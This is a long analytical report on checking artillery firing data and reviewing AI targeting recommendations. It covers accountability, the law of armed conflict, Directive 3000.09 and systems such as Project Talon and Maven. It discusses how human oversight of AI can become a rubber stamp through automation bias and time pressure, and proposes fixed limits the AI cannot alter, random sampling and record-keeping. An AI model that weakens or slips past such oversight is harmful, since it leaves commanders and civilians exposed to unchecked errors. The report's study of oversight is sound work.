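The radiotherapy studies are the closest match for the computation itself. In both cases, a second calculation from the same request is checked for agreement with the first within a tolerance. But IROC recalculated with software, while a soldier using a chart makes mistakes of his own. A chart check would therefore raise more false alarms, and might miss more errors when the soldier is out of practice.

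Hospitals and artillery differ most in time pressure. A hospital physicist who finds a discrepancy can usually investigate it before the patient arrives, but a fire direction center may have less than a minute. Someone in a hurry is more likely to glance at the first answer and agree with it. Hospital results therefore probably overstate how well checking would work in an urgent mission, and they apply best to planned targets.

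The rarer errors are, the less likely it is that a check's alarms are real. Suppose a check detects 72% of faulty results, as the recalculation did, and wrongly stops 5% of correct ones (an assumed figure). If 5% of results are faulty, about 43% of its alarms will be real. If only 0.1% are faulty, as in the earlier artillery example, about one alarm in 70 will be real, and checkers will probably start to ignore the alarms.

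Edward, Glenn and colleagues report in *Dose calculation errors as a component of failing IROC lung and spine phantom irradiations* that 22% of spine phantom tests and 15% of moving lung phantom tests failed between 2013 and 2019. The sources used here give no comparable current figure for firing data, and a modern computer is unlikely to be wrong that often. Errors at the guns and in messages may be more common. US Army researchers in 1944 counted about three communication errors per mission, so a read-back might catch errors often enough to keep people alert.

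The experiments with pilots and nurses, who were qualified professionals doing familiar work, give little reason to expect better training to protect soldiers from the students' mistakes. Soldiers know their computer well, but many use a chart only a few times a year, so it is tempting to accept the computer's answer when the two disagree.

Most of the monitoring experiments are also old and used simple equipment, but the problem they describe persists. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the same tendency can weaken people's control over AI systems, even when a person is formally in charge.

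### Which features of a check have support

Recalculating the answer has the strongest support, at least for large errors. Kry and colleagues compared recalculation with a physical measurement, so they didn't directly show that it works better than having a person inspect the first answer. But the results from students who watched an automated aid and nurses who missed a planted wrong dose give good reason to doubt inspection. The recalculation used separate machine data, which also supports loading the data independently. Knight and Leveson's programs show that separate calculations can still share mistakes.

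The case for checking without seeing the first answer is reasonable but less direct. Primed checks brought no measurable benefit in the children's hospital, and independent checks did better in one small simulation. A large randomized trial comparing the two would be much more convincing. But hiding the first answer takes almost no effort, so a center doesn't need strong evidence to justify it.

Experiments partly support making one named person responsible for each check. In Cymek's experiments, people kept up their effort when they expected feedback on their own performance. Putting a name on a form does not provide that feedback, and Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from imposed accountability. A center that wants checkers to keep up their effort should give each one a separate task and tell them how many planted errors they found.

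Teaching people about automation bias is also worthwhile, because it takes little time and reduced one kind of error by about a third in Skitka's experiment. Reminders and orders to verify did not reliably help, so a sign above the computer is unlikely to help much.

These studies didn't test whether both operators should start again after a disagreement, whether safety officers should come from outside the unit, or whether withholding the elevation prevents more accidents than an order to wait. There are good arguments for all of these recommendations, but a unit that adopts them should watch for side effects, especially delay.

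Artillery units could themselves test the most important feature of an independent check, which is that the checker works out his own answer before seeing the computer's. In dry training missions, an instructor could plant errors in the computer's data and choose at random whether the checker sees the computer's answer first. If hiding the answer raised the detection rate from 70% to 90%, a test with about 62 planted errors in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten fire direction centers, each with five planted errors a month, could finish in under three months. They would need somewhat longer if some crews were much better than others, because repeated tests of the same crew provide less information than tests of different crews.

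## Who answers for the result

When a shell lands in the wrong place, investigators ask who was responsible, and they may mean any of three things. A soldier can have a duty to carry out a step correctly, such as measuring a deflection on a chart. He can have the authority to order the guns to fire or to stop. He may also have to answer for the result to a commander, an inquiry or a court. Different people often hold these three responsibilities. For example, a private at a firing chart has to measure correctly and can call "hold," but he can't order anyone to fire.

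### Dividing the work and the answerability

The *Battery or Platoon Fire Direction Center SOP* assigns separate duties to each person in the center and requires the fire direction officer to review and approve the solution on every mission.

The table adapts this division to a center that checks a computer's firing data. The rows for the gun commander and the safety officer draw on the older US manual for gun batteries, the 2025 range regulation and British practice. The last column is mostly a proposal, because these rules describe duties in detail but rarely specify who answers for what.

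| Person | Has to do correctly | Can order or stop | Answers afterward for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer operator | Enter the inputs from the original message and record the mission | Can stop the guns, but sends the elevation only after approval | His own entries |
| Checker | Work out a separate solution and report any difference | Can hold the mission, but can't release it | His own figures, and reporting what he found |
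| Fire direction officer | Make sure the comparison happens and apply the safety limits | Releases or withholds the firing data | The decision to release |
| Gun commander | Check the settings, shell, fuze and charge | Orders the gun to fire, or refuses | What the gun actually fired |
| Safety officer, if there is one | Carry out the checks that come with the appointment | Can stop the guns | Those checks |
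| Commander | Train, certify and staff the unit, and order the check | Can order, forbid or stop fire | Everything the unit does, including how it checks |

If something looks unsafe, anyone on the position can order check firing, which stops the guns at once. They should not have to prove an error first. Only a named officer who has looked into the reason for the stop should be able to order firing to resume.

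People in the center stand in for one another, so a duty roster doesn't show who approved a particular mission. The Salisbury Plain inquiry couldn't even establish which lieutenant had been in charge of safety.

A commander who assigns a checker is still responsible for the result. The US Army's regulation on command policy, AR 600-20, makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do, even when they delegate part of the work. This is reasonable, because the checker controls only his own measurement, while the commander decides how many people are on duty, whether they have a chart and how large a difference they can ignore. If the commander puts three people on a night shift that needs four and the check lapses, he has to explain why he left nobody free to do it, though the checker may also have to explain why he skipped it.

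A commander can answer for a result without being guilty. If a checker copies the computer's answer and claims to have worked it out himself, the checker is the one who deserves punishment, but the commander still has to explain how this went unnoticed and keep it from happening again. Armies do sometimes hold people outside the gun crew responsible. After the fatal accident at Fort Bragg in 2014, the US Army disciplined officers as well as the crew.

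### How a check can preserve accountability

If a computer produces the firing data and nobody checks them, everyone involved can claim afterward to have trusted the computer. An independent check should make this harder, because a named person has the information, time and authority to refuse, and leaves a record of what they did. But this works only if all of these conditions hold for the person actually on duty, and any of them can fail.

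Whoever checks the firing data should enter his own name for each mission, next to his own solution. If an officer signs once for a whole shift, his signature doesn't show that he looked at any particular mission.

Getting the checker the right information is harder. He can discover that the computer's deflection is wrong if he has the observer's original message, a chart and the printed tables, but if he has only the operator's screen, he could refuse only on a hunch. Even with all of these, he can't tell whether the target is a mortar or a farmhouse, so he shouldn't have to answer for that. His entry should therefore state what he compared, such as "Deflections 3,286 and 3,284, both from the written request," which is much more useful to an investigator than "checked."

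Clock times can show whether the checker had enough time to compare the data. If comparing two full sets of firing data takes at least five seconds, and the record shows an approval two seconds after the second solution, the checker probably didn't compare them. The Naval Safety Center's *Afloat Weapons Negligent Discharges*, a safety bulletin for US warships, applies the same reasoning to maintenance. If the instructions allow two and a half hours for a job and a team routinely finishes in 45 minutes, supervisors should treat that as a red flag. When most approvals in a month are too quick, the likely cause is the workload or the routine, so replacing one soldier won't fix it.

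The checker's authority to refuse depends on what happens if he does nothing. If the center withholds the elevation until he agrees, the gun can't fire without him, but if the computer sends everything at once, the gun fires unless he steps in. Future US targeting may look more like the second arrangement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished doctrine from April 2026 that foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring." A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A person monitoring the machine can still stop it, but only if he notices the problem in time, and the monitoring experiments suggest that people often don't.

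Whoever checks the data must also be able to stand by a refusal when a superior is impatient. In Vietnam, a commander overruled his batteries' correct objection after two minutes. The SOP has the officer review and approve solutions "to include any violations of safety data." This probably means he must look into a violation, but someone in a hurry could read it as permission to approve one, so a unit should state in writing which meaning applies.

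Giving a superior some power to overrule an objection is reasonable, because he may know things that a private at a chart doesn't. But he should first have to hear and respond to the objection, then record his name and reason. From then on he, not the person who objected, answers for the decision.

A check that meets these conditions preserves accountability for the calculation, but one that fails any of them may only give the unit another person to blame.

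### When everyone has signed

One objection to adding checkers is that each signature gives the other signers a reason to be less careful. Testimony to the British inquiry and Cymek's experiments both support this. After an accident, the operator can also say that he relied on the checker, the checker that he relied on the officer's approval, and the officer that he relied on both.

It is best to give each person a different question to answer and separate evidence to answer it with. The operator is responsible for confirming that his entries match the message, the checker for confirming that a separate calculation agrees, and the gun commander for the charge. The checker then can't rely on the operator's signature, because it covers only the entries. The fire direction officer alone is responsible for releasing the data.

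When each soldier answers for only part of the data, the one responsible for the deflection may notice an odd fuze setting and leave it for somebody else. A unit can require everyone to speak up, although it is very hard to prove afterward what someone noticed. On balance, the objection to a second checker applies when he repeats the same check, but not when he has evidence of his own.

### Blaming the last person

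Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

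Newspaper headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures." Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but they acted on wrong information. Much less blame went to the people who designed the control room, or to the managers who kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

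In artillery, too, a person can be blamed for a computer's error. If a soldier on a busy mission had forgotten to correct the opening height for the SADARM shell, an investigator could truthfully have cited human error, even though the program had supplied the wrong height.

The Naval Safety Center's bulletin covers nine near misses in which crews fired ships' weapons by accident or in an unsafe direction. The Center attributes all nine to personnel error and reminds the operator, "You, as the operator, are responsible for where your ordnance impacts!" But the contributing causes it lists include inexperience, a lack of qualified supervision, and poor planning, which an operator usually doesn't control. The Center may well be right that following the procedures would have prevented every incident, but reminding operators of their responsibility doesn't give them qualified supervision.

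Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate her idea, so they show that the nearest person can be blamed but not how often this happens. Investigators don't always blame that person. At Camp Pendleton, for example, they blamed the fuze and not the Marines.

Removing the checker wouldn't solve the problem either, because the operator, the officer and the gun commander could still be blamed, and they would have less evidence to defend themselves with. Elish's objection is therefore mainly about how armies judge people after an accident. But it also counts against a check that could never have revealed the fault, especially if a headquarters uses that check to justify accepting poor software.

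An independent check gives the checker a fair chance to catch many errors. But if both solutions relied on the same wrong gun position, a good record will show this and help clear the checker. An investigator who is unsure can give the same inputs and the same amount of time to ten trained checkers who don't know about the accident. If seven of them miss the error, the fault lies with the procedure, and punishing one soldier won't help.

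The people who supply the software also have to answer for it. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon rules that took effect on September 8, 2026 make developers fully accountable for code they generate with AI. A person has to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and developers have to record the models and versions they used. If a ballistic routine written this way turned out to be wrong, an investigator could examine the developers' work as well as the fire direction center's.

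It is less certain that the people who run military AI projects will monitor how their systems perform in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The survey covered officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but a soldier who checks firing data on a chart could easily be watched more closely than the program that produced it.

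### What the law of armed conflict requires

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States has never ratified it but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

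The protocol doesn't mention firing data. Its duty to verify covers what the target is, which a second computation can't test. Accuracy falls under the duty to minimize harm, because a shell aimed at a lawful target can kill civilians if it lands 500 meters away.

"Feasible" means roughly what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander whose battery has hours to prepare fire on a target beside a village would struggle to argue that a one-minute check wasn't practicable. He would have a much better argument if his own troops were about to be overrun. The law leaves the number of checks, the method and the tolerance to armies.

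The case is clearer when nobody has resolved a disagreement between the two solutions. If the check solution puts the shells on a row of houses and the officer fires without finding out why, he will find it hard to show that he took feasible precautions. A unit that orders a check therefore creates evidence that a court could use against it. This risk doesn't justify skipping the check, but it is a good reason to decide beforehand what happens after a "hold."

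The legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower than the US Army's rule that commanders answer for everything. Broadly, a commander can be criminally liable for crimes committed by his subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and failed to do what he could to prevent or punish them. An honest mistake in a calculation isn't normally a war crime, so the doctrine will rarely apply to one. Military discipline is more likely to apply. In the US armed forces, dereliction of duty covers neglect as well as deliberate failure. Whether a skipped check calls for a court-martial or more training is a matter of judgment.

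### What Directive 3000.09 requires, and whether it has changed

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on autonomous weapons. Designers must make these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates them must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the weapon's safety rules.

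The directive doesn't apply to unguided munitions, so ordinary artillery shells fall outside it. It is less clear whether the directive covers the software around the gun. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that identify possible targets for an operator, rank them or decide when to fire. A network that did this for artillery might count as one, but a computer that only calculates a deflection probably wouldn't.

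Even where the directive applies, it doesn't require anyone to compute firing data twice. Human judgment over the use of force concerns the decision to attack, and a commander can make that decision carefully and still fire on wrong data. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that "appropriate levels" of judgment has no agreed definition. US diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive is more specific about testing. It requires developers to test a system under realistic conditions before troops use it, and to test later changes to make sure that critical safety features still work. Those tests are probably more useful to a fire direction center than the phrase about judgment, because they can find faults that would also affect the center's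 own check.

The directive is now under revision. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. This is the directive's first fixed revision schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rapid update if the new version shortened testing or curtailed the judgment of commanders and operators. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

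In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz describe the same White House order as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. That is the order's general approach, but its section on accountability covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and doesn't address who answers for a shell that lands in the wrong place.

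In September, RBC-Ukraine's *США і Росія домоглися, щоб людина не перевіряла обрані ШІ військові цілі*, which relays a Washington Post report, said the United States was still revising the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon had issued a new version by December 2026, so anyone who needs the current rule would need to check for an edition later than January 2023.

International rules don't fill the gap. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* reports that in early September 2026 US and Russian diplomats removed a provision from a draft UN text that would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. The draft wasn't binding, and the provision concerned the choice of target, so it wouldn't have required anyone to check the firing data.

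### A record that an investigator can use

Neither the law nor the directive specifies a record for firing data, so the unit has to design its own. The record should allow an investigator to follow a mission from the request to the shot without relying on anyone's memory.

| What to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The observer's request as received | Whether the error was already in the message |
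| The inputs to each solution, with their source and age | Whether both solutions used the same wrong value |
| The software version and the edition of the printed tables | Whether a known fault could be the cause |
| Both complete solutions, including first answers that someone later changed | Whether the checker reworked his figure to match |
| The difference, the tolerance and the safety limits in force | Whether the center should have stopped |
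| The name of each person and the job he was doing | Whom to ask |
| The times of the request, both solutions, the comparison, the release and the shot | Whether the comparison came before firing and took long enough |
| Every hold and override, with the names and reasons | Who knew about a problem and who decided to go ahead |
| The settings, charge and fuze that the gun reported | Whether the mistake happened at the gun |

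In an invented example, the computer gives a deflection of 3,286 mils at 14:02:25 and the check gives 3,240 at 14:03:05. The checker calls "hold" at 14:03:10. Ten seconds later, the officer releases the computer's data and enters "troops under fire" as his reason. The shells land about 460 meters to one side, at a range of 10 kilometers. The inputs show that the computer was still using the guns' previous position. An investigator can see that the checker did his job and that the officer knew of the difference, and can then ask whether the officer could have compared the gun positions in those ten seconds. If the unit had kept only the data it fired, there would be no record that the checker had called "hold", and he would seem careless too.

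The unit should report overrides to the next headquarters as well as record them, because an officer who knows that someone outside the unit will read his reason has a motive to make sure it is a good one. US policy on autonomous weapons has a parallel. Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy secretary of defense waive its senior review when the military need is urgent, and AGORA lists *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* as an enacted provision on notification of such waivers.

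The computer can log its inputs and times automatically, but the checker should enter his own solution. Anyone who corrects an entry should leave the original readable. The unit should set the computer, the radio log and the guns' displays to the same clock, because investigators on Salisbury Plain couldn't match the surviving logs to the guns.

The SOP has the center close its journal every 24 hours, which is a convenient time to send a copy to the battalion. In combat, a single copy could burn with the vehicle carrying it. The records also show where the guns were and what they fired at, so the unit has to protect every copy from the enemy.

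The SOP calls for keeping the records permanently, which is practical for digital files. If each record takes 20 kilobytes and a center fires 2,000 missions a year, five years of records fill about 200 megabytes. Where a unit can't keep everything, five years is a sensible minimum, since witnesses to the Salisbury Plain accident gave evidence almost three years after the shell landed. Once anyone reports an injury or a stray shell, or makes a complaint, nobody should delete anything related to it until every inquiry and prosecution has ended. National rules on official records may require units to keep them longer.

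A soldier can still invent entries, so an investigator should compare the checker's handwritten times with the computer's log. If forty check solutions from one night all have times ending in a zero or a five, the checker probably filled them in at the end of his shift.

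## Checking AI outputs that no one can recompute by hand

It is fair to ask a checker why he missed a wrong deflection, because he could have worked out the right one. For a given gun, target, charge, trajectory and set of conditions, there is one correct deflection, and a soldier with a chart can get within a few mils of it. He has no comparable way to check an AI system that picks out a vehicle in a drone video and recommends firing at it.

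### A calculation and a recommendation

A ballistic computer follows rules that people wrote down, while an AI system that recognizes targets has learned from many examples which patterns usually go with, say, a rocket launcher. It gives the most likely answer for a new image and may add a score, such as 92%. Nobody can work out that score with a pencil and a printed table. A person could in principle repeat the system's millions of multiplications, but would get the same score with the same errors.

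An analyst can look at the same image as the AI and decide whether it shows a launcher. This gives a useful second opinion, but no tolerance in mils can settle a disagreement between them. Recommendations about which target to strike first are even harder to check, because two good officers may want different things from the same attack.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly contrasts older automated weapons, whose failures people could usually understand afterward, with trained systems, which are hard to predict in conditions unlike their training data. The SADARM fault was of the older kind. Once somebody had found it, the manual could tell soldiers how many meters to add or subtract. If an AI system sometimes mistakes a farm trailer for a launcher, its developers can retrain it, but they can't print a correction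 for soldiers to apply by hand.

Whether people can check a system's output depends more on having another way to get the answer than on whether the system uses AI. A soldier with a chart could check an AI system's firing data like any other computer's. If a system reports a truck at a crossroads, anyone who can see the crossroads can confirm it. Checking becomes difficult when nobody can look, or when the question is what the truck is for.

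Suppose a system mistakes a farm trailer for a launcher and passes on its exact coordinates. The computer gives a deflection of 3,286 mils and the chart gives 3,284 (invented figures). Both are right for those coordinates, so the shells hit the trailer. The table shows how the usual checks apply to this mission.

| Step | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request back | The coordinates arrived intact | What is at the coordinates |
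| Plotting the target on a map | It is clear of known friendly troops and restricted areas | Whether it is a launcher |
| Computing the data a second time | The settings fit the coordinates | Whether anyone should fire there |
| Applying the safety limits | The shells should land in the permitted area | Who else is in that area |
| Checking the gun and the charge | The crew did what the center ordered | Whether the order was right |

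A center that doubts an ordinary request can ask the observer what he sees. When software has combined satellite images, radio signals and drone video into a recommendation, the center may have nobody to ask, because no single person has seen the target.

### What people and software do in current systems

Project Talon is a targeting initiative led by V Corps, a US Army headquarters with units in Europe. *AI on the Frontline* (Blanco, 2026), the Army's description of a video, covers the 41st Field Artillery Brigade's use of Project Talon in an exercise on March 6, 2026. In the tactical operations center, the AI analyzes data from many sources and recommends targets, and a soldier makes the final decision.

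The Army says its training program ensures this. Training is a weaker safeguard than a technical barrier, since a well-trained soldier can still approve a target too quickly when busy. The description doesn't specify what evidence the soldier sees or how long he has to review it. It also doesn't mention firing data, so there is no basis for assuming that Talon computes them.

The same brigade had tested a language model, CamoGPT, in May 2025. Maxwell, Roger and Davis, in *Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo*, report that planners gave it documents such as the expected enemy positions, a list of priority targets and ammunition forecasts. CamoGPT produced several targeting plans in under five minutes and exposed gaps in surveillance that a hurried staff might have overlooked. It couldn't analyze terrain, and it lacked the judgment to interpret what the commander wanted. Language models have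 improved a lot since then, so some of those weaknesses may be gone. Compatibility with AFATDS was only planned. A direct link would remove typing errors, but it could also remove a person who reads the coordinates as they pass between the systems.

V Corps also uses the Maven Smart System, which flags objects such as enemy vehicles in surveillance video for analysts, according to Blanco's *The Brain of the Battlefield* (2026). CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes the use of Maven in a May 2026 exercise in Morocco. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said that a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier took three minutes. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it.

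A 2025 National Guard trial used AI closer to the work of the fire direction center. AI and drones supplied the data for requests for fire, so soldiers no longer had to relay it by hand. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that a request took seconds instead of minutes. The software prepared the request, but DVIDS doesn't report that it computed the gun's settings.

In October 2025, Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025) reported that artillery leaders hoped AI would scan the battlefield and tell soldiers where to aim, but thought the technology wasn't ready. Newer fire control equipment doesn't necessarily involve AI. Taylor's *Digital fire-control system launched by BAE Systems* (2026), which covers the June 2026 launch, mentions connections to sensors and other networks but no AI in the computation.

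### Fifteen hundred targets a day

*Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (Wright, 2026) is the Army's transcript of a press call about an exercise in Europe. Brigadier General Steven Carpenter, who commands the Army's senior long-range fires headquarters there, said his forces needed to develop, track and pass on "a minimum of 1,500 targets" every 24 hours. One of his officers, Colonel Jeffrey Pickler, called this "beyond the human scope" and said the answer was AI and automation.

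The figure is a goal for a large war and covers a whole theater and many kinds of weapon, so no single battery would receive 1,500 targets. Someone still has to review them all. The next table shows how long that would take at an illustrative ten minutes per target, with three other rates for comparison.

| Targets per day | One target every | Staff hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 26 minutes | 9 |
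| 500 | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 83 |
| 1,500 | 58 seconds | 250 |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 833 |

The lowest and highest rates come from the Army, which told the Government Accountability Office that it had identified 55 targets a day with AI and might reach 5,000 with better tools. Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'* quotes the news site 404 Media on these figures. The rate of 500 a day is an average from the war with Iran. *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer declared under oath that US forces had used AI to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours (Schogol, 2026).

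Reviewing 1,500 targets at ten minutes each takes 250 staff hours, which 21 people could just cover in one 12-hour shift without breaks. That is a lot of trained analysts, but a large headquarters could find them if it considered the work important enough. Pickler was describing the whole job of finding, developing, striking and assessing targets, which needs far more people than a ten-minute review.

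Targets arriving in bunches are a bigger problem than the daily total. With 11 reviewers on duty, the headquarters can handle 66 targets an hour, slightly more than the average of 62.5. If 150 arrive in one hour, 84 will be left over. Even if the remaining 1,350 arrive evenly over the rest of the day, the reviewers will need more than 11 hours to clear the backlog, and many vehicles will have moved by then. The headquarters should decide beforehand what to do when reviewers fall behind, as a fire direction center should for its checker. It is better to drop or postpone some targets than to cut every review to two minutes.

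### The military case for speed and human decision

Commanders have good reasons to want this software. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. Some of that information might have located an enemy launcher before it fired or shown that civilians had moved into a building. Even without AI, a slow staff working from old information can make terrible mistakes.

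The savings in labor may be very large. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes a team of 20 doing work that took 2,000 people in 2003. Speed also protects soldiers, because a launcher located in three minutes is more likely to still be there than one located in three hours. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Schogol that China, Russia and other adversaries intend to let weapons fire without a person deciding, and an army that always waits for a person to decide could lose some exchanges against them.

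Senior officers defend both the speed of AI and the human role in decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign in Iran, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula distinguishes AI that supports the process from AI that controls it. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, from West Point's Modern War Institute, would keep people responsible for judging whether a strike is necessary, whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate and whether the rules of engagement allow it.

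This division of work is sensible, but it works only if the person has enough time and evidence to disagree. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, compared autonomous weapons with software that advises on targets and found that both affect the human role in targeting decisions. Someone choosing among five targets on a screen never considers a sixth that the software left out, and may not see why it included those five.

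Some of the time that AI saves can be spent on review. If the three-minute decision in Morocco had included ten more minutes of checking, it would have taken 13 minutes, still about nine times as fast as the two hours that Leonguerrero remembered. The crew of a parked command vehicle can probably spare those ten minutes, but a launcher crew about to fire may not be able to, in which case the commander has to weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of being wrong.

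Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to stop using any AI as the basis for targeting decisions until rules and safeguards exist. A moratorium would prevent errors from the software, but staffs would again leave information unread, the problem Votel described. A fair comparison would need error rates for staffs with and without AI, and none of these sources gives them.

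### What witnesses told Congress in September 2026

On September 16, 2026, the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from rights groups and research institutions. None was a serving officer or Pentagon official, so the hearing mostly presented the critics' case.

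Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button doesn't prove that a person has control. Her point applies to Talon, since "a soldier makes the final decision" could describe either a careful review or just a click. Approval times would help to distinguish the two, as they do for firing data. The share of recommendations that reviewers refuse would also help, because 1,500 approvals in a row would mean either that the software is extraordinarily good or that nobody is really checking it.

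Joe Chapa, of the University of Massachusetts Boston, explained that AI systems fail statistically, and that a small change in the input can change the result. A wrong stored offset affects every mission in the same way, so a unit can find it and fix it. But an image recognition system might identify 98 launchers correctly and miss two that look much like the others to a person. A single result, right or wrong, is little evidence of how often the system fails, so an auditor needs many cases, with the exact input and software version for each.

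Those records don't always exist. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the commission that it was hard to trace AI's part in harm to civilians. Asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. A fire direction center can at least record the name and version of any software that recommended the target.

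A week after the hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defense officials that the rush to adopt AI may have led to faulty operations, and they asked for an investigation (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). The letter shows that they were concerned, but since it was a request to investigate, it isn't evidence of a particular error.

### Separate evidence and fixed limits

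The closest substitute for a second computation is separate evidence about the target. A bill introduced in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after it became law, with an exemption for missile defense, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A commander's approval would not be enough without that separate evidence.

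Which checks count as separate is less obvious. An analyst who looks at the same image as the software is a separate person using a separate method, but the input is shared, so a good decoy will fool both. A second drone provides a new image, but if the same model interprets it, the method is shared. A soldier who can see the target is a better check than either. The evidence also has to be relevant to the right question, and the radar fix on the friendly mortars in Vietnam was not.

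If a drone takes 20 minutes to confirm a target with separate evidence, confirming 1,500 targets a day takes 500 drone hours, or about 21 drones over their targets at all times, not counting the flights there and back. An army without enough drones could reserve these checks for targets near civilians and those that rest on a single source.

Fixed limits take much less work. A separate program, which the AI cannot alter, could block any target within a set distance of a listed hospital, or any that nobody has observed in the past half hour. A soldier with a map and a clock can check both rules by hand. The same program could stop a reviewer from approving more than six targets an hour, which would leave an average of at least ten minutes for each.

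Like the safety limits on a gun, these rules can't show that a target is the right one. They don't protect a hospital that is missing from the list. People also need a way to correct bad entries, and anyone who can change an entry can weaken the limit. Two named people should have to approve any change, and no change should take effect during a mission.

### Sampling and testing before use

A headquarters that can't review every target in depth can pick some at random and examine them thoroughly before anyone fires. Suppose that 30 of 1,500 daily recommendations (2%) are wrong, and that analysts spend an hour on each of 75 chosen at random. They will find one or two of the wrong ones on average, and on about one day in five they will find none. The other 28 or 29 will go on to whatever lighter review the headquarters uses.

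Sampling therefore does little to protect the people near any particular target, but it is useful for measuring the software's error rate. After a week, the analysts will have examined 525 targets and can estimate that rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. If it climbs from 2% to 6%, perhaps because the enemy has started using decoys, they will probably notice within days. The selection has to be random, because reviewers who choose their own cases tend to pick easy or interesting ones.

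Testing before use can find faults before they endanger anyone. The US Army trains its target recognition software for drones on images from a range of environments and has tried it with an operational unit, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. A live flight test in Arizona is planned next. Good results in the desert would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show how well the software works in a wet forest.

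Testing the software alone also leaves out the person using it. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that standard tests of AI models reveal little about time pressure, military hierarchy or people's tendency to rely too much on the answers they are given. The remedy is to test people and software together. An instructor could put false targets into an exercise, count how many get past the software and how many of those get past the reviewer, and check how both numbers change in the tenth hour of a shift.

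A result from one unit may not hold in another. In V Corps, Major Jeffrey Wilson told Blanco that AI tools need inputs, definitions and supporting data that match how a unit works, and may otherwise produce inconsistent results. A unit should therefore repeat at least a short version of the test when it changes its data sources or gets a new version of the model.

### Why agreement can mislead

People still check the system's work at several steps. Pickler's team measures success by how often the system agrees with a roomful of analysts, and he wants agreement on 90 to 95% of target sets. Agreement is a reasonable measure during development, but at 1,500 targets a day, that rate would still leave 75 to 150 disagreements, and the percentage doesn't show whether the system or the analysts are right about them.

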